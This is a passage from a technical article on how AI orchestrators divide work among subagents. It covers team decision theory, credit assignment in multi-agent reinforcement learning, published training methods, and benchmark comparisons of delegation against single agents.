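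Somebody has to do that reasoning, though, because the managers may not find the best ceiling by improving their own rules one at a time. If neither contributes anything, a manager who starts to contribute loses 0.2 on every unit while output stays at zero, so neither has a reason to change. At higher ceilings, anything a manager contributes above the other's ceiling is wasted, and contributing up to it is worthwhile as long as the other has at least a 20 per cent chance of matching the contribution. Neither manager can therefore improve alone on any common ceiling from 0 to 80, but only 60 is best for the team.

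Varaiya calls rules like these "person-by-person satisfactory", and Xu and colleagues point out that they are the Nash equilibria of a game in which all the players have the same payoff. The team's best plan is always one of these equilibria, but worse plans can be too. If an orchestrator improves a plan by asking each subagent in turn whether it could do better, all of them may correctly answer no even when a much better plan is available.

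Radner found conditions under which this can't happen. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) gives a version of his theorem that mainly requires the team's cost to be a convex and differentiable function of everyone's actions. If that and some technical conditions hold, and no small change to any one member's rule would help, then no larger or joint change would help either. Arrow's example has diminishing returns, but its output has a kink, and so isn't differentiable, wherever the two managers' contributions are equal. At those points, a small increase by both managers can help even though an increase by either alone does not.

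Many choices in software are all-or-nothing, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Suppose two subagents each maintain half of a program that uses an old library. The program is worth 6 as it is and 10 if both halves move to a new library. If only one half moves, the program no longer runs and is worth nothing. Neither subagent should move its half alone, but an orchestrator can see that both halves should move by comparing just two whole plans.

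*Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts that John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that the general team problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best plan in every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Radner had already found an important exception, in which the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions and the cost is quadratic. In that case, the team can do as well as possible with rules that are linear in what each member observes.

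This exception covers only teams in which no member's action affects what another member sees. Varaiya reports a counterexample by Hans Witsenhausen in which one agent's action affects what a later agent observes. The distributions are still normal and the cost quadratic, but the best rules are no longer linear. Subagents that work in sequence are usually in this position, since one subagent's output is often most of what the next one sees. An early subagent then has to consider how useful its output will be to later ones as well as how good it is in itself, and a local score may easily leave out this usefulness.

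## What are subagents rewarded for in training?

A subagent does whatever its training has made likely, usually without first calculating prices or marginal contributions. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a task many times, give each attempt a number called a reward, and adjust the model so that actions followed by above-average rewards become more likely. When several subagents share a task, developers also have to decide whose actions a good result should reinforce, a problem called credit assignment. It arises for a single agent too, because one final result may follow hundreds of steps.

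A developer can reward each subagent for its own part, for the result of the whole team, or for what its part added to that result. In the search for the fault, suppose the first subagent always searches module A. The second subagent's average reward is then:

| Reward | Second subagent searches A | Second subagent searches B |
|---|---|---|
| Local: 1 if it finds the fault itself | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Team: 1 if either subagent finds the fault | 0.6 | 1 |
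| Marginal: the team reward minus what the first subagent achieves alone | 0 | 0.4 |

Under the local reward, the second subagent learns to repeat the first one's search. The team and marginal rewards favor searching B by the same amount, because they differ only by the 0.6 that the first subagent earns whatever the second one does. Like Wolpert and Tumer's rewards, the marginal reward is less noisy than the team reward, but calculating it for a language model may mean running the whole task again without the second subagent. The team reward needs only one check of the final answer.

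### Splitting a shared reward

Researchers worked on this problem with small neural networks before anyone trained language models to delegate. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) considers agents that receive only a single joint reward. If each agent learns from that reward on its own, it mostly sees the effects of the others' actions. If one central learner controls everybody, it has to compare combinations of actions, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the team. Both approaches did worse than a third one, known as VDN, which estimates the team's expected reward as a sum:

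Q(team) = Q1(what agent 1 has seen and does) + ... + Qn(what agent n has seen and does).

Training compares only the sum with the team's reward, and the network learns how to divide that sum into terms, one for each agent. Each agent then takes the action that makes its own term highest. Because the terms are added together, these separate choices also produce the highest sum, without a search through combinations of actions. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) interprets this division as learned credit assignment, in which an agent's credit depends on how well its situation and action predict the team's result.

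VDN builds the package principle into the network as an approximation that makes learning manageable. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that only the sum of VDN's terms estimates an expected reward, so a single term isn't necessarily the value of a part. The paper presents QMIX, which allows any function that never falls when one of its terms rises, instead of only a sum. QMIX can therefore represent the value of a project worth research times writing plus a data set, while VDN can only approximate it.

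*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) lets agents act separately under an even weaker condition, requiring only that their individually best actions together form the jointly best combination. Additivity and monotonicity both guarantee this, but neither is necessary. The condition is weaker than separability across parts because it doesn't matter how the agents rank the actions they won't take. It can still fail when one agent's best action depends on something that only another agent can see, as with Arrow's two managers, each of whom should contribute no more than the other has.

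### A good plan that averages badly

Son and colleagues show the limits of VDN and QMIX with a small game. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Second agent: action 1 | Second agent: action 2 | Second agent: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: action 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| First agent: action 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| First agent: action 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

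Early in training, the agents act roughly at random. Against a random partner, action 1 averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3, while actions 2 and 3 each average (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. Each agent therefore learns to avoid action 1, which makes action 1 even worse for its partner. They settle on a payoff of 0 instead of the 8 they would get if both chose action 1.

The agents narrowly miss the best plan. If the partner takes action 1 with probability p, action 1 is worth 8p − 12(1 − p) on average, and each of the others is worth −12p. Action 1 is better if p is above 3/8, and a random partner takes it with probability 1/3. A small initial bias towards action 1 in both agents could have led them to the best plan.

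VDN's sum can't represent this table. The closest additive fit to the nine payoffs gives −6.2 when both agents take action 1, −4.9 when only one does and −3.6 when neither does, so it ranks the best pair of actions last. QMIX can't represent the table either, because whether action 1 is better than action 2 depends on what the other agent does. Son and colleagues report that neither method found the best pair.

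Their own method, QTRAN, did find the best combination of actions. During training, QTRAN separately estimates the joint value, which doesn't have to be a sum, and derives the individual scores from that estimate. If both agents can see everything relevant, the scores must add up to the true value of the best combination, and to at least the true value of every other combination. In this game, a score of 4 for action 1 and 0 for the other actions would work. The scores add up to 8 when both agents take action 1, which is correct, and to 4 when only one does, which is 16 too high. That error does no harm, because action 1 still has the highest score for each agent.

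So two agents that act on separate scores can get the payoff of 8. The agents in the game fail because they learn their scores by averaging over a partner's random behaviour. But QTRAN has to learn the joint value first, which can be difficult in a larger problem. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also cautions that QTRAN's proofs don't establish that it can represent every task for which suitable scores exist, and that more recent methods often outperform it.

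### Training the orchestrator and freezing the subagents

Some developers avoid the problem of rewarding subagents by not training them. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, took this approach in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The orchestrator learns through reinforcement learning when to create subagents and what to assign them. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model, so the result of the task doesn't change them. The orchestrator treats their reports as observations, much like search results.

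Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing them. Training everything together can be unstable, and the final result is poor evidence about any one subagent. A correct answer may include faulty work by some subagents, and a wrong answer may include good work by others. The orchestrator's reward is

λ1 × r(parallel) + λ2 × r(finish) + r(performance).

The last term scores the solution to the whole task. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because it otherwise tends to do everything itself. That term alone would encourage it to create subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards it for assigning subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot reduces λ1 and λ2 to zero over the course of training.

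Suppose that working alone earns a performance score of 0.6, while a clumsy first attempt at delegating earns 0.5, plus scores of 1 for creating subagents and 0.9 for finished subtasks, each multiplied by a weight. If both weights start at 0.2, delegating earns 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.88, so the orchestrator keeps practising it. Once the weights reach zero, delegating earns more than working alone only if practice has raised its performance score above 0.6.

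The reward starts as a mixture and by the end depends only on the whole result. Until then, the orchestrator could earn the middle term by assigning subtasks that are easy to finish but contribute little. Freezing has a more permanent drawback, because a frozen subagent can't learn to be more useful to the others, even though the orchestrator can learn to work around its weaknesses.

Moonshot also limits the length of each attempt. For each stage, it counts the orchestrator's own steps and adds only those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 steps. A fourth subagent that needs 5 steps would add nothing to the count, and the fastest of the three could take up to 10 more steps without raising it. How much a subagent's work adds to the count therefore depends on how long the others take.

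On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K2.5 scored 78.4 per cent with subagents and 60.6 per cent without them. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many pieces of information, it scored 79.0 with subagents and 72.7 without, and subagents let it reach a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. These comparisons measure the benefit of delegating, but not how much any term of the reward contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case of a trained orchestrator, but says outsiders can't reproduce the details of the training.

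An outside test suggests that K2.5 learned to run subagents in parallel. In *SwarmBench* (2026), K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but its time saving was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

### Separate credit for separate decisions

Training also has to assign credit to the orchestrator's own decisions. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, train a planner that divides a task into subtasks and then decides how to carry out each one. It can assign a subtask to a single model, combine several models' answers, or have several models debate, choose between answers, or review one another's work. If the final answer is wrong, the planner may have divided the task badly or given a single model a difficult subtask that needed several.

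Wu and Lu's system, DEORCH, therefore samples several divisions of each training task and several collaboration plans for each division, and runs them all. It assigns credit as follows:

- A collaboration plan's credit is its reward minus the average reward of all the plans for the same division.
- A division's credit is the average result of its plans minus the average over all the divisions.

Suppose there are two divisions with two plans each. The first division's plans score 1 and 0, and the second's both score 0. The divisions average 0.5 and 0, so relative to the overall average of 0.25, their credits are +0.25 and −0.25. Relative to the first division's average, its successful plan gets +0.5 and its other plan gets −0.5. If the planner instead received one reward for both decisions, each failure of the bad plan would also discourage the planner from choosing the first division.

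All this credit comes from the result of the whole task. For collaboration plans, DEORCH multiplies the result by exp(−βc), where c is the number of calls to the models and β sets how much each call counts against the plan. A failed attempt earns nothing, however few calls it made.

The method ignores the difference between a division's average result and its best one. A division that always succeeds with one of four plans and never with the other three averages 0.25, so it ranks below a division that succeeds 40 per cent of the time with any plan. The same averaging steered the agents away from action 1 in the matrix game. It should do less damage here, because the planner sees the division before choosing a collaboration plan. As long as the planner keeps trying the first division, it can learn which plan suits that division, and the average will rise.

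Wu and Lu tested versions of the planner on eight benchmarks that cover mathematics, programming, question answering, planning and the use of tools:

| Version | Average score | Calls to models per task |
|---|---|---|
| Both decisions made at once, one shared reward | 48.5 | 6.29 |
| Decisions made in two stages | 49.2 | 7.33 |
| Second stage also sees how well the available models suit each subtask | 49.6 | 7.52 |
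| Separate credit added | 51.9 | 7.78 |
| Charge for calls added (full system) | 51.5 | 5.35 |
| Learned division, but one model for each subtask | 50.4 | 1.68 |

Separate credit produced the largest single improvement, 2.3 points. The last row suggests that most of the benefit came from dividing the task well, because the planner's collaboration choices added only 1.1 points while more than tripling the number of calls. The differences are small, so repeated training runs would make them more convincing.

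DEORCH doesn't train the models that do the work, and a separate program chooses among them. When a subtask needs several models, the program usually picks the strongest first. For combined answers and debates, it then prefers models that correctly answer test questions the first one gets wrong. The program therefore chooses teams partly by something close to marginal contribution, while the planner's credit comes from whole results.

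### An objective without a matching reward

The stated aim of a system and the signal that trains it can be quite different. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, define the orchestrator's objective as the average of

success − λ × cost,

where λ sets how much success a unit of cost is worth. This objective judges the whole attempt. But Ruan and colleagues don't use it as a reward for reinforcement learning. They train a small orchestrator, Qwen3-8B, to imitate about 2,000 attempts by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. The training makes each decision more like the stronger model's decision in the same situation. It therefore scores the orchestrator step by step, and it penalises a different way of delegating even if that would have worked equally well.

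On the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, imitation raised the small orchestrator's accuracy from 57.0 to 68.5 per cent and its average cost per question from $0.36 to $0.68. Under the stated objective, this is an improvement only if an extra dollar per question is worth less than 36 percentage points of accuracy. Imitation doesn't account for this trade-off, so the higher cost isn't surprising.

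A second method does use the results of whole attempts. Ruan and colleagues gave another model records of complete attempts, including their success and cost, and had it rewrite the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds. When the orchestrator could choose among several models for its subagents, accuracy rose from 72.1 to 75.2 per cent and cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. This is better at any value of λ, although the gain in accuracy amounts to only five questions. The rewriting model also saw only six attempts in each round and had to infer which decisions affected the results.

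Neither method trains the subagents, but results still depended on what the orchestrator told them. On 50 GAIA questions, AOrchestra answered 96 per cent correctly when the orchestrator selected relevant background for each subagent, 86 per cent when it passed on only the instruction, and 84 per cent when it passed on everything.

### Training the subagents too

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, train the orchestrator and subagents together. One model with 4 billion parameters fills both roles. It can do a task itself or give part of it to a fresh copy, which can delegate in turn, so the copies form a tree. Their method, SERA, alternates between three rewards:

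- For carrying out work, the copy at the top receives R, the result of the whole task. Every other copy receives a score from 0 to 1 on a rubric, which is a weighted list of success criteria that its parent wrote before the work began.
- For delegating, a copy receives R multiplied by the share of the tree's leaves that the delegation covers. A leaf is a copy that doesn't delegate any further.
- For writing rubrics, a copy earns more if its rubric ranks verified successes at a subtask above verified failures.

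SERA therefore mixes rubric scores with whole-task results. A copy's reward is its rubric score minus the average result of other attempts at the whole task. If the rubric score is 0.9 and the other attempts average 0.4, the copy gets +0.5 even if its own tree fails. This is useful for teaching competence, since a subagent that does good work shouldn't be penalized for another's mistake.

But a rubric scores a single subtask and may not account for the rest of the plan. In the search for the fault, a copy could earn full marks for searching module A thoroughly even if another copy was already searching it. The parent could add a criterion that rules out duplicate searches, but the training of rubrics doesn't specifically encourage this. SERA compares rubrics with success at the subtask, not with the subtask's usefulness to the whole plan.

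The reward for delegating does favour the better plan in this case. Two searches make two leaves, so each delegation earns half of R. If both copies search A, they succeed 60 per cent of the time, and each delegation earns 0.3 on average. If they split up, each delegation earns 0.5. Searching A twice lowers R on average, so the reward discourages it without having to identify the redundant search.

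Equal shares don't show which delegation mattered in a particular attempt. A leaf that solves the hardest part counts the same as one that formats the answer. Lyu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest weighting leaves by importance. The formula also gives full credit for passing the entire task to a single copy, if that copy succeeds, because the delegation covers every leaf even though the task was never divided.

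Lyu and colleagues compared SERA with an earlier method, Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), which labels each copy's work as a success or a failure. They used a crafting game, where a program can check every subtask, and TextWorld-Sync, a set of text-based tasks in which subagents share resources or depend on one another. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Crafting game | TextWorld-Sync | Hardest TextWorld-Sync tasks |
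|---|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.9 | 51.9 | 3.0 |
| RAO with the delegation reward | 68.9 | 51.3 | 1.5 |
| Rubric scores, without training the rubrics | 72.3 | 51.1 | 9.3 |
| Rubric scores, with trained rubrics | 74.8 | 60.3 | 5.4 |
| Full SERA, including the delegation reward | 74.3 | 65.1 | 22.9 |

More detailed local scores were not enough by themselves. Untrained rubrics helped in the crafting game but not in TextWorld-Sync. Training the rubrics to agree with verified outcomes added 9 points in TextWorld-Sync. Rewarding them for spreading out the scores, whether or not better work scored higher, reduced success in the crafting game from 74.8 to 65.8 per cent.

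The delegation reward made little difference in the crafting game, where the subtasks are nearly independent, but it raised success on the hardest TextWorld-Sync tasks from 5.4 to 22.9 per cent, a gain much larger than the variation between runs. This is some evidence that credit tied to the whole result matters most when the parts interact. However, success on the medium tasks fell from 92.6 to 85.0 per cent with the reward, and adding it to RAO didn't help. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model in two artificial environments, so the pattern may not hold for larger systems.

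### Does separate credit teach separate valuation?

The gains in DEORCH and SERA support the claim that more specific credit helps a model learn. They don't establish that the trained model values the parts separately, meaning that the better choice for one part stays the same whatever the rest of the plan is. Credit determines which choices training reinforces, and the choice reinforced for one part could still depend on the others.

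Separate rewards and separate valuation can each occur without the other. In the matrix game, both agents always receive the team's full payoff, but each still learns to value its own actions by averaging over what the other might do. In DEORCH, collaboration plans get their own credit, but the planner chooses them after seeing the whole division into subtasks. It can learn to assign a debate to a subtask in one plan and a single model to the same subtask in another, so its choices need not be separable.

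K2.5's subagents had already learned to act before Moonshot froze them, probably in large part by completing tasks alone. A model working alone was assigned the whole task, so it had no larger plan to consider. If a subagent now ignores the rest of the plan, it may have learned to do so in that earlier training, even though the orchestrator's reward depends on the whole result.

A direct test would give a subagent the same assignment twice and change only what it is told about the other subagents' work. For example, the assignment could be to help find a fault, and in one version the orchestrator would mention that another subagent is already searching module A. A subagent that searches A in both versions is valuing its own search separately, while one that switches to module B is taking the other search into account. Ordinary benchmark scores can't distinguish these subagents if neither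 receives the message, because both will then search A.

An equivalent test for an orchestrator would change one part of a plan and check whether the orchestrator revises the other parts. Training on whole results should encourage these revisions, but only if the training tasks have parts that affect one another. Moonshot designed many of K2.5's training tasks around searching independent sources at the same time, and an orchestrator could do well on such tasks by just adding up what each subagent is likely to find.

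## What do working orchestrators divide, and what do they judge as a whole?

Whatever rewards a model was trained on, its developers also give it written instructions about delegation, which largely determine what a subagent sees and who accepts its work. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for delegation in office work, includes a full plan for one task, from the first division to the final check. The researchers wrote the plan as an ideal answer, not as a record of a run, but in one experiment they required an orchestrator to follow plans like it.

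### One survey and nine subagents

A doctoral student wants a survey of recent research on language models and reasoning. The task is to read two web pages about writing surveys, find five papers, and then produce a spreadsheet comparing the papers and a slide presentation about them. Before delegating, the orchestrator reads the student's style files, sets the spreadsheet's columns and decides which agent will write each file. It then sends out nine subagents in three waves.

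| Wave | Subagents | What each subagent receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | One gets the web pages and the orchestrator's notes on the style files, the other gets the paper database | Advice on structure, or a list of candidate papers |
| Second | 5 | The identifier and title of one paper | The paper's method, main dataset, key finding and number of sections |
| Third | 2 | The same finished set of facts, and one file to write | The file's location and the results of a check |

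A subagent in the second wave has no access to the other four papers, and it gets only the parts of the student's request that the orchestrator has copied into its brief. Ding and colleagues therefore rule out briefs such as "paper row 3", which make sense only to someone who has the whole list. The subagent returns a short record that also notes any missing or conflicting information.

The orchestrator makes the decisions that involve several parts. It chooses all five papers after the first wave, so it can notice if two of them make the same point. Five subagents that each picked the most relevant paper might all have picked the same one, just as the two subagents looking for a fault both searched module A. After the second wave, the orchestrator checks that each paper appears exactly once, sorts the papers into categories and calculates the averages. Both writers receive these results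 and are not allowed to recalculate them. Finally, the orchestrator compares the spreadsheet with the slides before declaring the task finished, which the subagents have no tool to do.

The plan divides the reading and writing among subagents, but the orchestrator does the selection, classification and final comparison itself. A subagent that finds its paper is an early draft of another subagent's paper can report this, but it can't replace the paper.

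### Instructions for coding agents

Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, come with general rules instead of a plan for each task. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instructions for both.

Anthropic warns Claude Code that a new subagent knows only what is in its brief, and that the orchestrator will see only the subagent's summary. Detail gets lost in both directions, and neither side can tell what the other has missed. The orchestrator can't watch a subagent work, and the subagent will report its mistakes as confidently as its findings. Anthropic advises the orchestrator to state the goal, list what it has already ruled out, point to the relevant files and keep the scope narrow. Anthropic takes an orchestrator's inability to write a clear brief as a sign that it doesn't understand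 the task well enough to delegate it.

However, more context isn't always better, because Anthropic also tells the model that a subagent given a hypothesis tends to confirm it. To get an independent review of code, the orchestrator should send the code without its own conclusion. Withholding that conclusion improves the judgement of the whole, because the second opinion doesn't depend on the first.

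Claude Code can also create a "fork", a copy of the orchestrator that starts with the entire conversation so far, and Codex has a similar option. This removes much of the problem with briefs. But a fork doesn't receive what the other forks do after it splits off, so two forks looking for the same fault could still both start with module A.

OpenAI asks Codex to delegate concrete, self-contained subtasks. When several subagents edit code, each should change different files. Codex should keep tightly coupled work for itself, along with anything its own next step depends on. When a subagent finishes, Codex should quickly review the changes before integrating them.

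Anthropic and OpenAI both discourage casual delegation. Anthropic's rule is "When in doubt, don't spawn", and OpenAI tells Codex not to create subagents unless the user or the project's instructions ask for them. Models may not follow these rules, so the rules are better evidence of what developers want than of what orchestrators do.

The rules for accepting work also differ. In the version of the benchmark used to compare models, Ding and colleagues told the orchestrator to trust any result that satisfied its "return contract", the agreed form and content of the reply. This rule judges each result on its own, so it can accept one that contains every required field but leaves out something another part needs. Codex's review of the changes could catch such a gap, but only if the orchestrator compares each change with the rest of the program.

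### Do the rules make the parts separable?

Giving subagents separate files prevents them from overwriting each other's work, but it doesn't prevent incompatible choices. Even if the two halves of the earlier program were in separate files, one subagent could still move only its half to the new library and break the program.

The rules help more when the orchestrator has already settled what the parts have in common. A large mathematical project shows how this can work well and how it can go wrong. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a team of agents that translated a theorem from quantum physics into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The core of the result has about 62,000 lines of code in 233 files.

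The subagents couldn't see the orchestrator's conversation. Each had its instructions, the files it was supposed to edit or read, and sometimes notes from earlier work, such as a list of statements already known to be false. By convention, subagents working in parallel had different files to edit, but the software didn't enforce this.

Lean makes much of this work separable. Once the agents have fixed the exact statement of a lemma (an intermediate result), any proof that Lean accepts will do. Another subagent can use the lemma without knowing its proof, and a separate agent can shorten the proof later without affecting anything else.

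Lean can check a proof, but not whether the theorem is the one Lu and colleagues intended. Early on, the agents assumed that two normalisation conditions held at the same time, which is generally impossible for the systems in question. The assumption made the theorem easier to prove, and the agents built many later lemmas on it. Every part passed its local test, and Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the theorem covered a much smaller class of systems than intended.

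The agents shared a document, called a blueprint, that stated the definitions and results in ordinary mathematical language and linked them to the code. An automated reviewer compared the blueprint, the code and the original papers. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the blueprint in six rounds, finding 10 to 30 problems each time. After they pointed out that the statement was wrong, the agents reorganised the proofs. The recorded cost of the models was $20,206 for the whole library, which is much larger than the core.

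Lu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was getting the agents to formalise what people meant. Division may not have caused the problem, since a single agent could have made the same convenient assumption. The team didn't run a single agent for comparison, and they argue that no single session could reliably hold the source papers, the library and the state of the proof at once.

This suggests a more exact way to describe good delegation. Let z stand for the decisions that several parts share, such as the statement of a lemma or the list of five papers, and let x1, ..., xn be what the subagents choose afterwards. The value of the whole is then

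V(z, x1, ..., xn).

This can be separable across the subagents' choices once z is fixed, even if the best z depends on what the subagents can do. An orchestrator that settles z first makes the remaining parts separable, or nearly so, whereas one that only writes self-contained briefs treats them as separable even if they aren't.

Fixing z can also cause a problem if the choice turns out to be wrong. Suppose one subagent writes code that saves data and another writes code that loads it. The program is worth 10 if both use format A, 8 if both use format B, and nothing if they use different formats. The orchestrator chooses A, so each subagent can do its part without watching the other. Then the first subagent discovers that A can't store some of the data, which lowers the value of using A to 4. If only that subagent switched to B, the program would be worth nothing, so its best choice is to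 carry on with A. It would be better for both to use B, but that will only happen if the first subagent reports the problem and the orchestrator changes both briefs.

Park and colleagues measured a different kind of independence by having a model label each step of an agent's work with the earlier steps it relied on. On average, 1.3 steps could run in parallel at each stage of short tasks, compared with 2.7 in tasks with more than 100,000 tokens of context. (A token is a fragment of text, and providers charge by the token.) They then calculated from the same runs that removing the history each step didn't need would have cut input tokens by 8 per cent in the shortest tasks and 33 per cent in the longest.

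These figures support giving subagents separate contexts, but not separate scores. Two searches of module A would count as independent because neither uses the other's output, but the second adds nothing. The labels also record only what an agent used, which may be less than it should have used. If an agent chose a file format without checking what the rest of the program expected, that mistake would make its work look independent of the rest.

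### Anthropic and Cognition on parallel agents

Two companies published opposing advice on parallel agents in June 2025. Anthropic argued for them in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. On the company's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 directing a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. This task can be split by company, because an agent can look up one company's board without knowing another's.

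The gain required many more tokens. Anthropic reported that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, the web research test on which Moonshot also evaluated Kimi K2.5, token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit of delegation may therefore have come from doing more work, which a single agent might also have done if given more tokens.

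Early versions of Anthropic's system also duplicated work. When the orchestrator gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic had the orchestrator give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice about tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The company still considered multi-agent systems a poor fit for tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another, including most coding.

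Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against parallel agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. It imagined two subagents building a copy of Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that doesn't suit the background or move like the bird in the original game. Showing both subagents the user's full request would help, but they might still choose different visual styles because neither can see the other's work.

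Cognition concluded from this that agents should share their full histories, not only messages, and that every action involves unstated decisions that may conflict with another agent's. It recommended a single agent that works through the task in order. If the history grows too long, another model can compress it into the key events and decisions.

The example combines two kinds of failure. The Mario background is a misunderstanding, which a better brief or a better model could prevent. The clash of styles is an interaction, since each style might be fine with a matching partner. As with the file formats, an orchestrator could prevent the clash by choosing one style in advance, but a game involves many such decisions, and the orchestrator would have to anticipate them all.

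The two companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic was mainly describing searches and Cognition was mainly describing code, but both thought closely connected parts were hard to divide. Anthropic's later instructions for Claude Code are fairly close to Cognition's position. They recommend delegating when the orchestrator has independent work to run in parallel, or needs only the conclusion from reading many files, and they include a search subagent that can't edit anything. The similarity may reflect the difference between coding and research more than a change of mind.

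### Comparisons with a single agent

To learn whether dividing the work helps, researchers have to compare teams with single agents under similar conditions. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), keeping the tools and token budgets the same. They tested 180 configurations, using models from three families on four benchmarks. The configurations included single agents, independent agents that didn't communicate, agents under a central orchestrator, agents that discussed the task as equals, and teams that combined an orchestrator with discussion between agents.

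The results depended strongly on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can examine different sources separately, central coordination improved performance by 80.9 per cent over a single agent. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, where each crafting step changes the materials available for the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues also estimated that errors multiplied 17.2 times among independent agents but 4.4 times under a central orchestrator, which suggests that checking the parts matters.

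Because the token budgets were equal, the improvement in financial analysis can't come simply from using more tokens. But equal budgets make the losses harder to interpret, because a team has to divide its budget among its members and use some of it on messages between them. The poor results in planning could come from this overhead as well as from the way the steps interact.

Ding and colleagues tested eight models on 166 office tasks. Each model did every task twice, once alone and once with the option to delegate to specialised subagents, such as one for academic papers and another for spreadsheets.

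| Model | Tasks in which it delegated | Solved only with delegation available | Solved only alone | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 57 | 26 | 9 | +10.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 121 | 20 | 3 | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 131 | 16 | 9 | +4.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 25 | 26 | 20 | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 104 | 7 | 5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 118 | 11 | 11 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77 | 15 | 22 | −4.2 |
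| GPT-5.6 Sol | 154 | 9 | 45 | −21.7 |

Across all eight models, the option to delegate turned 130 failures into successes and 124 successes into failures, so it barely changed the average success rate. It usually raised costs. The average cost per task rose by $4.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.00 for Qwen-3.8-Max, but fell by $0.40 for Kimi-K3.

Delegation didn't cause all of these changes. Of the 26 tasks that MiniMax-M3 solved only when it could delegate, it did 24 without using a subagent, and Kimi-K3 did half of its 26 without one. The instructions about delegation may have led the models to plan more carefully, or the models may have been luckier in one run than in the other.

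The limits also favoured the teams. Each agent could take up to 100 steps and hold 128,000 tokens of context, so an orchestrator with five subagents had far more of both than a model working alone. In one task, Kimi-K3 ran out of steps on its own but succeeded with subagents in 67 critical steps. Critical steps, a measure Ding and colleagues took from Moonshot, count only the slowest subagent in each wave, so the team may have taken more than 100 steps in total. The comparison shows that delegation can get around a limit on each agent, but it doesn't show that delegation makes better use of the same amount of computing.

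### Why did delegation fail?

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in almost every task, including 93.5 per cent of those for which Ding and colleagues had judged a single agent sufficient. They attribute 33 of its 45 lost tasks to errors or unchecked results that passed from one agent to another. In a task about the workload of teaching assistants, for example, one subagent studied the data in only a few steps and sent back a summary that omitted important details. The subagents that produced the spreadsheet and emails relied on that summary. The team failed after 41 steps, although the same model had solved the task alone in 21.

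The loss occurred at the handoff. The writers depended on the data, but it was reasonable to have one subagent study it for all of them. The same division might have worked if the summary had been complete, or if the orchestrator had checked it against the data before passing it on. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same problem in 14 of its 22 lost tasks.

Poor scheduling explains other losses. One task required three documents about course enrolment. GLM-5.3 had its subagents read the course data in parallel and then write the documents in parallel, which took 23 critical steps, compared with 36 when it worked alone. GPT-5.6 Sol used four subagents on the same task but ran them one after another, which took 63 critical steps, compared with 25 alone. The task's structure can't explain why delegation helped one model and hindered the other, because both did the same task.

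Sometimes a subagent was unnecessary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sensibly gave five research topics to five subagents, then assigned a sixth to write up the results. The sixth took 70 steps, more than the 51 the model needed for the whole task when working alone.

An experiment with the prepared plans helps distinguish bad division from other problems. Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a plan like the one for the survey in every task where they thought delegation was worthwhile. It followed the plans closely, but its success rate was about the same as when it worked alone. Their normalised scores imply that the model and its subagents needed about 13 per cent fewer critical steps on the tasks they solved but cost about 3.2 times as much. Better division therefore made this model faster but no more accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining failures came from weak subagents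 or from parts that didn't fit together.

Their list of twelve reasons for worse results doesn't settle this either. It includes misdirected work, repeated work and failure to finish the final assembly, but has no category for individually acceptable parts that clashed. To count such cases, researchers would have to grade each part separately, confirm that the handoffs were complete, and then grade the assembled result. If every part passed but the whole failed, the cause would probably be the interaction between the parts.

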